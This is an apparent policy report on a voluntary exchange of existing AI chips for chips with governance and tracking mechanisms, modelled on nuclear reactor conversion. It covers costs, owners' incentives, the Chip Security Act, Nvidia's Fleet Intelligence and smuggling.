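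*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) covers the handling of old chips in much more detail. Its draft treaty, which aims to stop anyone from developing AI far more capable than people, would gather existing chips at supervised sites instead of replacing them. Governments could buy the chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who agree to supervision.

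Neither proposal has governments supply governed chips in exchange for ungoverned ones. The sequence below takes its census and its checks on old chips from the two proposals. The offer and the delivery are this report's own additions, modeled on reactor conversion.

1. Governments count the existing chips and record who owns them and where they are.
2. A public agency offers each owner governed chips, money or both.
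3. The agency delivers the governed chips in batches.
4. The owner surrenders an equivalent batch of old chips before the next delivery.
5. Inspectors check the serial numbers of the surrendered chips against the census. They then certify that the agency has destroyed the chips, retrofitted them or moved them to a supervised site.

A data center could exchange 1,000 chips at a time and keep most of its machines running, avoiding a long shutdown like the one at Ghana's reactor. Exchanging chips in batches would also limit what a dishonest owner could gain by taking new chips and keeping the old ones.

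### Counting the chips

A census would probably identify most owners quickly but have more trouble locating the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China, not counting smuggled chips, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI also looked for the largest data centers, but those it identified held only 15% of the chips.

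Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Aarne and Petrie think this concentration would make it fairly easy to cover a very high share of chips, although a government could press companies to falsify their records. They would exempt consumer graphics cards, which they consider impractical to recall.

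The draft treaty would give each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update their registers every 90 days. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues allow two years to find the smallest of these clusters. Two years seems more realistic, because satellites reliably detect only sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s.

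*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chips will become much harder to bring under supervision if they keep spreading to small owners, and recommends steering small buyers toward renting computing power instead.

### When an owner would accept

An owner who is free to refuse will accept an exchange if:

Value of the new chips − expected cost of being governed + subsidy ≥ value of the old chips

The old chips are worth what the owner could earn by keeping or selling them, whichever is more. The cost of being governed includes lost speed, paperwork and the chance that the mechanism will fail or someone will misuse it. For example, an owner who sees a 10% chance of losing the use of $400 million worth of chips should count that as a cost of $40 million. Installation and downtime reduce the value of the new chips.

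### An exchange of 10,000 H100s

Suppose the agency offers governed versions of Nvidia's B200 to the owner of 10,000 H100s. No governed B200 with strong protections exists yet, so this example uses the ordinary B200's price. *The market behind AI hardware*, the website of the trading platform Stoa, listed H100s at $25,860 and B200s at $43,860 in 2026. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 and draws up to 1,000 watts instead of 700. A data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

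The example sets the cost of being governed at 5% of the new chips' value. Petrie and Aarne thought AI developers would accept an extra cost of that size if regulations required it. The table compares a one-for-one exchange with exchanges that keep either computing power or electricity use the same.

| | Before | One-for-one | Same electricity | Same computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 H100s | 10,000 B200s | 7,000 B200s | 4,348 B200s |
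| Computing power, in H100s | 10,000 | 23,000 | 16,100 | 10,000 |
| Power for the whole site | 14 MW | 20 MW | 14 MW | 8.7 MW |
| Electricity per year at full load | 123 GWh | 175 GWh | 123 GWh | 76 GWh |
| Market value of the chips | $259 million | $439 million | $307 million | $191 million |
| Subsidy the owner needs | – | None | None | $77 million |
| Most the owner would pay | – | $158 million | $33 million | Nothing |
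| Lowest public cost | – | $281 million | $274 million | $268 million |

The owner would refuse a one-for-one exchange only if being governed cost more than $180 million, or 41% of the new chips' value, but the site would need 6 more megawatts of electricity. An exchange for the same computing power needs a subsidy because the 4,348 new chips are worth $68 million less than the old ones, before counting the cost of being governed.

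The lowest public cost is nearly the same in all three cases because the agency always has to give the owner enough to cover the value of the old chips and the cost of being governed. It could in principle charge for anything beyond that, but it would not know the most each owner would pay. If it gave the new chips away, the one-for-one exchange would cost $439 million and the exchange for the same electricity would cost $307 million.

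These figures are rough. They leave out the cost of servers, networking, installation and lost work, and B200s do not fit into servers built for H100s. Used H100s may also sell for less than Stoa's listed price. If they were worth less than about $18,100 each, the owner would accept an exchange for the same computing power without a subsidy.

The agency could match the old computing power with fewer, newer chips. Tom's Hardware gives the H100 a score of 16,000 and Nvidia's B300 a score of 60,000 on the performance measure in US export rules. On that measure, 2,667 B300s would match 10,000 H100s. But the B300's score probably reflects very low-precision calculations, so its advantage would be smaller in work that needs more precision.

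### Paying owners with faster chips

Reactor operators could rarely expect this kind of gain, since LEU fuel at best matched the performance of HEU fuel. A chip agency could offer faster chips, which many owners might prefer to cash. But a more generous exchange leaves the owner with more computing power. If the mechanism later failed, the owner in the one-for-one example would have more than twice the ungoverned computing power it started with.

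The effect on the world's total computing power depends on whether chip makers can increase production. If their factories are at full capacity, other buyers would get 10,000 fewer B200s, and destroying the H100s would reduce the total. If the factories can make 10,000 extra B200s, the exchange would increase the total by the equivalent of 13,000 H100s.

Keeping the owner's computing power constant prevents only some of this growth. The exchange would free 5.3 megawatts at the owner's site, enough to run about 2,650 more B200s, and the owner could spend the $77 million subsidy on some of those chips. To prevent this, an agency would have to limit the whole site's computing power as a condition of the exchange. Owners would see that limit as another burden of being governed and would want a larger subsidy.

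New chips are also valuable to smugglers. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. An owner who could disable the mechanism might make far more by reselling the new chips than by using them. The agency would therefore need to check the chips it had delivered as well as those it had collected.

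### What to do with surrendered chips

Destroying the old chips is the surest way to keep them out of use, but in the example it would waste working hardware worth $259 million. Scher and colleagues would count broken or surplus chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, and would ban the resale of parts without permission. They suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody can repair them and use them in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose sending governed devices that fail to a trusted facility for destruction. Ansari describes a registry that would track each chip from factory to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

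The agency could instead rent out the chips at a supervised site. H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 of them would bring in as much as $240 million a year before running costs. The agency might recover much of what it spent on the exchange, but the chips would stay in use and inspectors would have to keep monitoring them.

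If inspectors can watch 10,000 old chips at a public site, they could probably watch them in the large data center where they already are, without an exchange. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of that size in place and move those with less than 1,000 H100s' worth of computing power. They consider payments most useful for clusters of about 16 to 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and small startups that move their chips into large data centers. Reactor conversion was different because even a guarded reactor held weapon-grade fuel that its own government could seize.

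Retrofitting the old chips would let the agency return them to their owner or offer them to the next owner as governed chips. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years if governments are already tracking the chips. That estimate is optimistic, since nobody has yet shown that a retrofit can resist a determined owner.

### When waiting is cheaper

Chips wear out and become obsolete, so governments could also require mechanisms on new chips and wait for owners to retire the old ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for this approach, comparing the transition to the phase-outs of leaded gasoline and ozone-depleting chemicals, which allowed years of continued use while new products met stricter standards.

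How long governments would have to wait is disputed. Mihir Kshirsagar argued in *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, December 2025) that old chips lose their value much sooner than the five to six years companies assume in their accounts. Nvidia releases new chips roughly every year, and each generation does more work per watt. The rental price of an H100 had fallen from more than $8 an hour to $2.10. Kshirsagar expected H100s to eventually earn less than it costs to power and cool them.

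In *What happens to old AI chips?*, Ma (2025) reported the opposite view from analysts at Alpine Macro. They pointed out that Google was still running seven- and eight-year-old chips at full capacity, and that better software had made Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, two to three times faster. Many companies need chips to run finished models, and that work doesn't always require the latest hardware.

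Market evidence from 2026 mostly supports the analysts. The October rental price was about 30% above Kshirsagar's figure, though the two may come from different indexes. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its share of the site's equipment use about 14 cents of electricity an hour, so power costs alone are far from making these chips uneconomic. A marketplace for used H100s and A100s opened in July, and buyers had requested as many as tens of thousands of chips at a time (SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026)).

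Demand for old chips makes it less reliable to wait for owners to retire them, because an owner may sell a retired chip to someone harder to supervise. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. An exchange would have to compete with such buyers. It could also push prices up by making ungoverned chips scarcer and more attractive to anyone who wanted to avoid oversight.

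Whether to pay now or wait depends on how fast the price is falling. If H100s lose 20% of their value over the next year, buying out the 10,000 in the example will cost about $52 million less in a year than it does now. Paying now makes sense only if governing those chips for that year is worth more than $52 million to the public. If prices hold steady or rise, as they have recently, waiting saves no money.

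A compromise would be to buy chips when their first owners retire them. The agency would pay far less per chip than in an early exchange. Stoa lists the A100 at $9,490, or 37% of the price of an H100. The agency could still keep the chips out of the second-hand market, and it would avoid buying new chips for owners who were about to upgrade anyway. The risk is that the chips would remain ungoverned during their most useful years.

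Waiting and then buying H100s is probably better than exchanging them early. Nvidia introduced the chip in 2022, and governed chips with strong protections may still be years away. Many H100s will be near the end of their accounting lives by the time those replacements are available. The main candidates for an early exchange would be the much more powerful chips that companies are buying now.

### The size of the task

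By January 2026 the world had AI chips with the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*).

Replacing all of that computing power would cost roughly $400 billion at the example's lowest rate of $268 million per 10,000 H100s' worth. The actual cost could be higher because such a large order would drive up chip prices. Replacing only the chips outside the five largest owners' hands would still cost about $117 billion. For comparison, the 2026 US budget for reactor conversion and uranium supply would cover about half of one 10,000-chip exchange.

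A program limited to older chips would cost far less. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, worth about $391 million at Stoa's price. The index covers only some of the world's clusters, so the full number of A100s is higher, but they are a shrinking share of all AI chips.

The stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that growth rate continued and every new chip were governed, the ungoverned share would fall to a third after one year and a ninth after two, even if no old chips were retired. The total amount of ungoverned computing power would stay the same, however. If new chips remained ungoverned, the computing power that an exchange has to replace would triple each year. Requiring mechanisms on new chips is therefore more urgent than exchanging old ones, and would keep a later exchange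 from becoming even more expensive.

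## Why chip owners might accept or refuse

A chip owner deciding whether to accept an exchange has to weigh the price offered against what they might lose by refusing. Operators of high-power reactors had to keep ordering fuel, and each order gave the supplier a chance to set conditions. A chip needs only electricity and cooling to keep running, but most owners also want software updates, repairs and the next generation of chips. A supplier or government could withhold these from anyone who refuses a governance mechanism.

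### What owners still need from suppliers

A supplier could threaten to withhold software updates, which fix security flaws and help chips run new kinds of models efficiently. The threat would be weak at first, because owners could keep using the old version, but it would grow as the software aged. Withholding repairs would give the supplier even less leverage, because large owners can keep spares and other firms can do the repairs. By mid-2025, about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that US rules had barred from China.

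Access to new chips matters much more, at least to some owners. If the world's AI computing power tripled every year, as it did in 2025, an owner with 1% of the total who stopped buying chips would have 0.33% after one year and 0.11% after two. A company that trains the most advanced models could hardly accept that. A university running small models might not mind, just as operators whose reactor cores would last the life of the reactor could ignore the conditions on HEU exports.

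This kind of pressure can replace some of the subsidy. In the earlier example, the owner of 10,000 H100s needed $77 million to accept governed B200s with the same total computing power. If refusing would cost that owner at least $77 million in lost updates, repairs and future purchases, the agency could make the exchange without paying the subsidy.

The threat also has to be believable. A chip maker that cuts off a customer loses the sale, and a competitor may take it. A government can apply the same condition to every chip maker under its control, so its threat is more believable.

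### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia has started to use its position as a supplier, but only on a small scale, by requiring newer foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The company will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

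The tool covers only about 0.5% of the world's leading AI chips. Nvidia named no penalty when it announced the requirement. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to customers who refuse, but that would not worry a company that already had all the chips it wanted.

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, but less than a year later it had become a condition of business for one group of customers. Owners considering any other mechanism may well expect the same.

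### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require tracking by law through the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that it is now in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chips. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would push American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

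Lawmakers released the text of the defense bill on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate and the president also have to approve it. The bill's prospects are good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. But the chip restrictions are in an early draft and could still be removed. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to remove a similar measure from that year's bill.

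In June 2026, Huizenga proposed a detailed version of the Chip Security Act in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The table shows when its deadlines would fall if it became law at the end of December 2026. The final law may set different deadlines.

| Time after enactment | What would happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce Department reports on possible mechanisms | July 2027 |
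| 270 days | Department proposes rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Exported chips must have a mechanism | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Department completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Up to 2 years after that study | Department may require stronger mechanisms | December 2030 |

The June text defines a mechanism broadly enough to include a location check by signal delay, a periodic inspection, or a statement from an American company that it still controls all its chips. The text covers only chips meant for AI data centers, and it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or, for location checks, any physical change to the hardware.

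The requirement would apply when a chip goes abroad, moves between foreign countries or changes hands within one. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. A foreign owner could keep running its existing chips without adding a mechanism, but would need one to sell them lawfully. That should reduce the resale value of chips without a mechanism, and so the price of buying them out in an exchange.

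The department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, which would supply the foreign part of the census that an exchange needs. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Rehman also notes that the original bill would have required mechanisms within 180 days instead of a year.

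The bill became weaker in other ways between March and June. The March version that Rehman quotes required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and made companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm. In Huizenga's June version, the mechanisms only have to go as far as the department recommends, and the reporting rule is optional.

Chip companies still object. In a March statement opposing the bill, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA (2026)). The industry has also pointed out that some data centers have no internet connection, so their chips could not respond to a location check. Inspections could cover those sites but would cost more.

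Nvidia belongs to the association, but its representatives reportedly took a different view in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, told MIT Technology Review that the Nvidia representatives' response in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes the interview, adds that they put nothing in writing. Foster's account is plausible, since Nvidia was already offering Fleet Intelligence. However, tracking chips that a determined smuggler is trying to hide is a harder engineering problem than locating a willing customer's chips, and Foster's account does not establish whether it can be done.

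Six companies told congressional leaders that tracking chips' locations would bring faster export approvals and larger sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a license to operate and to be verified before it could connect. Foreign buyers would have much more to fear from such a law than from a location check.

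### The dispute over the H20

China's government has already questioned whether an American chip contains hidden controls. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, to stay within US export limits. On July 31, 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips but published no technical evidence of a back door.

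Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also ruled out kill switches and spyware, arguing that hackers would eventually find and exploit any such control. He said that phone-tracking features were not a precedent because they are optional software that the user controls. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

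Beijing also wanted to help Chinese chip makers, so its stated concern about security may not have been its only reason. But the dispute shows that a bill can damage trust before it becomes law. Two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, the regulator used the idea behind it against a chip with no known tracking mechanism. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers also weakens Reber's distinction. Those customers can still see the software, but they can no longer choose whether to use it.

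American critics of the act make a similar point about buyers in other countries. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate would look like the US extending its control over exported AI technology, even though companies may have good commercial reasons to track their own chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that badly calibrated rules could erode the trust that supports American dominance in chips.

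### How a buyer could check a mechanism

In Nigeria, a handheld instrument was enough to confirm that the new reactor fuel was LEU, and nobody can remotely change the enrichment of fuel after it is delivered. The buyer of a governed chip, however, has to make sure that the mechanism has no hidden functions and that a later update will not add any.

Software is the easiest part to check. In 2025 Nvidia said it planned to publish the source code for the part of Fleet Intelligence that customers install. A buyer with the code can compile it and confirm that the result matches the program on its servers. The buyer can also route the tool's messages through its own equipment and block any it does not expect.

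A location check only needs to send the chip a random number and get back a signed reply. Even that reply could leak information, because many digital signatures contain a random component in which a dishonest designer could hide a few bits of stolen data. Some signature methods prevent this by allowing only one valid signature for each message.

Hardware is much harder. No buyer can examine every transistor in an H100, which is a good reason to put the mechanism in a small separate device. The buyer could then pick devices at random and take them apart in its own laboratory. If the seller had altered 1% of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 would be:

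1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that the laboratory can recognize an altered device. Testing whole chips this way would be expensive, since 300 B200s cost about $13 million. Sampling also gives little protection against a flaw in the original design, which would be in every device and might look like an honest mistake.

A buyer with a veto over updates could block changes it distrusts, but it could also block the repair of a flaw it was secretly exploiting. Without a veto, it has to trust the seller indefinitely. Requiring both sides to approve each update would prevent either from changing the rules alone, but a political dispute might then delay an urgent fix.

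Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department must give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms, but foreign buyers get no right to inspect those mechanisms. Adding that right would put little burden on the United States and would address part of the objection that Beijing raised in 2025, if Beijing meant it.

### What each kind of owner would gain and lose

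| Owner | Possible gain | Main loss | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud firms | Simpler exports to their own foreign sites | Control over very large investments | Their own chip designs |
| Allied governments | Faster or larger deliveries | Some independence from Washington | National projects, Chinese chips |
| Smaller cloud firms | Newer chips and a secure supply | Customers' privacy, freedom to resell | Other American chip makers, used chips |
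| Chinese companies with lawful chips | Faster chips, if both governments agree | Freedom from American monitoring | Chinese chips, rented foreign chips |
| Holders of smuggled chips | Legal status and official support | Secrecy and a high resale price | More smuggled chips, Chinese chips |

**Large US cloud firms** have the least reason to accept an early exchange. The five biggest owners can afford new chips without help, and Google and Amazon also design their own. Export rules give the US government no leverage over the chips these companies keep in the United States. Huizenga's version would let an American company vouch for its chips abroad if it kept secure control over their operation, repair and disposal.

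These firms would probably accept governed chips when they next replace their equipment if their competitors had to do the same, since a 5% loss of performance is much easier to accept when everyone has it. To get them to switch sooner, Congress would need to pass a law and probably provide funding.

**Allied governments** want a reliable supply. According to the version of the act introduced in the US Congress in 2025, tracking could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. Huizenga's version would only have the Commerce Department recommend where it might relax export controls for chips with the mechanisms. An ally would be wise to get a written commitment to the extra deliveries before agreeing. Ukrainian officials learned from the Bushehr deal that the United States might not deliver the future benefits it promises.

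The appeal of an exchange also depends on what other countries are selling. If China could offer an ally plenty of good chips without American tracking, the ally could refuse the exchange and still expand its data centers. Huizenga anticipated this problem with text that would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and too many foreign chips were not subject to them. The waiver would protect American sales, but it would drop the tracking mechanism where buyers could most easily refuse it.

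**Smaller cloud firms** are the most promising candidates. They depend on outside suppliers for new chips, and an exchange could give them equipment they would otherwise struggle to afford. Those outside the United States may have to install Nvidia's tool anyway. How much business they might lose depends on the mechanism. A location check reveals little about their customers, but a device that records what a chip is doing could drive away customers with confidential work. Some firms have also borrowed against their chips, so their lenders would have to approve the exchange.

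Enforcement officials also worry about them most. A US indictment alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert AI technology to China, which the company denies. Honest firms may welcome a way to prove where their chips are, because they could otherwise lose their supply if they came under suspicion.

**Chinese companies with lawful chips** might want an exchange that their government would not allow. The US government still permits H200 sales to China case by case, and the H200 has about six times the peak computing power of the H20 (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Exchanging an H20 for a governed H200 would be attractive on performance alone. But the Chinese regulator that objected to the H20 would have a stronger case against a chip with an acknowledged American governance mechanism. In July 2026, the Chinese government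 also denounced the measures now in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The defense bill would also restrict what the United States could offer, ruling out Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the bill would also cap shipments of certain other chips to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Chips supplied through an exchange would presumably count toward that cap.

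Chinese-made chips are a real but limited alternative. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of an H100's peak speed, and Huawei has since announced faster models. Production has been the main constraint. In June 2025 a senior US official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The MATCH Act is meant to limit output by restricting chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, though the defense bill would require licenses for remote access.

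Restrictions make American chips scarcer in China, which should make an exchange more attractive to companies there. They also give the Chinese government more reason to pay for a domestic industry. South Africa responded to the loss of American HEU by enriching its own uranium, and China has far greater resources. An American offer is likely to be worth less to a Chinese company the longer the restrictions last.

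**Holders of smuggled chips** would almost certainly refuse. To take part, they would have to admit they have the chips, and most are outside the reach of American law. They can also sell the chips in China at a high premium. An agency that matched those prices would reward smugglers and fund more smuggling.

Nobody knows how many smuggled chips there are. The estimate for 2024 and 2025 is more than 450,000, which according to Tavenner would have as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers in early 2026. These chips would add about 40% to Epoch AI's count of leading chips in China, which leaves out smuggled ones. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers at Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS used statistical models to estimate the rest.

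The total number of smuggled chips depends heavily on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Suppose the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips. The total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling were still hidden, and a million if 90% were. Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and any of these sales can hide a diversion. Better tracking of new chips could make future smuggling harder, but an exchange would do very little about the chips already smuggled.

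### Whether nuclear precedents help

The best argument for modelling a voluntary chip exchange on reactor conversion is that reactor operators cooperated when they could keep working. Smaller cloud firms resemble many of the operators who converted, because they have useful machines, limited money and a supplier they cannot easily replace. The chip agency might have an easier job because it can offer better performance.

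Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make random or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones. A chip exchange would need the same mix, especially after delivery, when an owner might sell some of the new chips and borrow others to pass a scheduled count.

An agency would negotiate with chip owners, and a few of them hold most of the computing power. Scale is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, even though there are millions of AI chips and only a few hundred research reactors. The combined share of the thousands of small owners may not justify the effort of exchanging their chips.

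Competition is a more serious difference. A cloud company that accepts slower or more closely watched chips may lose customers to a rival that refuses, a risk universities seldom faced when they converted their reactors. Converting reactors one at a time worked because each conversion was useful even if the next operator refused. The first chip owners to accept could be at a disadvantage until others followed, so an agency might have to sign up direct competitors together or pay the early ones more.

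The comparison is weakest on relations between governments. The United States, Russia and China all helped convert reactors abroad. Despite their many disagreements, they all wanted to keep weapons material away from other countries and thieves. No similar agreement exists on the danger of ungoverned chips. Washington is restricting China's supply, and Beijing suspects that the chips that still arrive contain hidden controls. Under those conditions, an exchange might work among American companies and allies, but Chinese owners would be unlikely to join without an agreement between the two governments.
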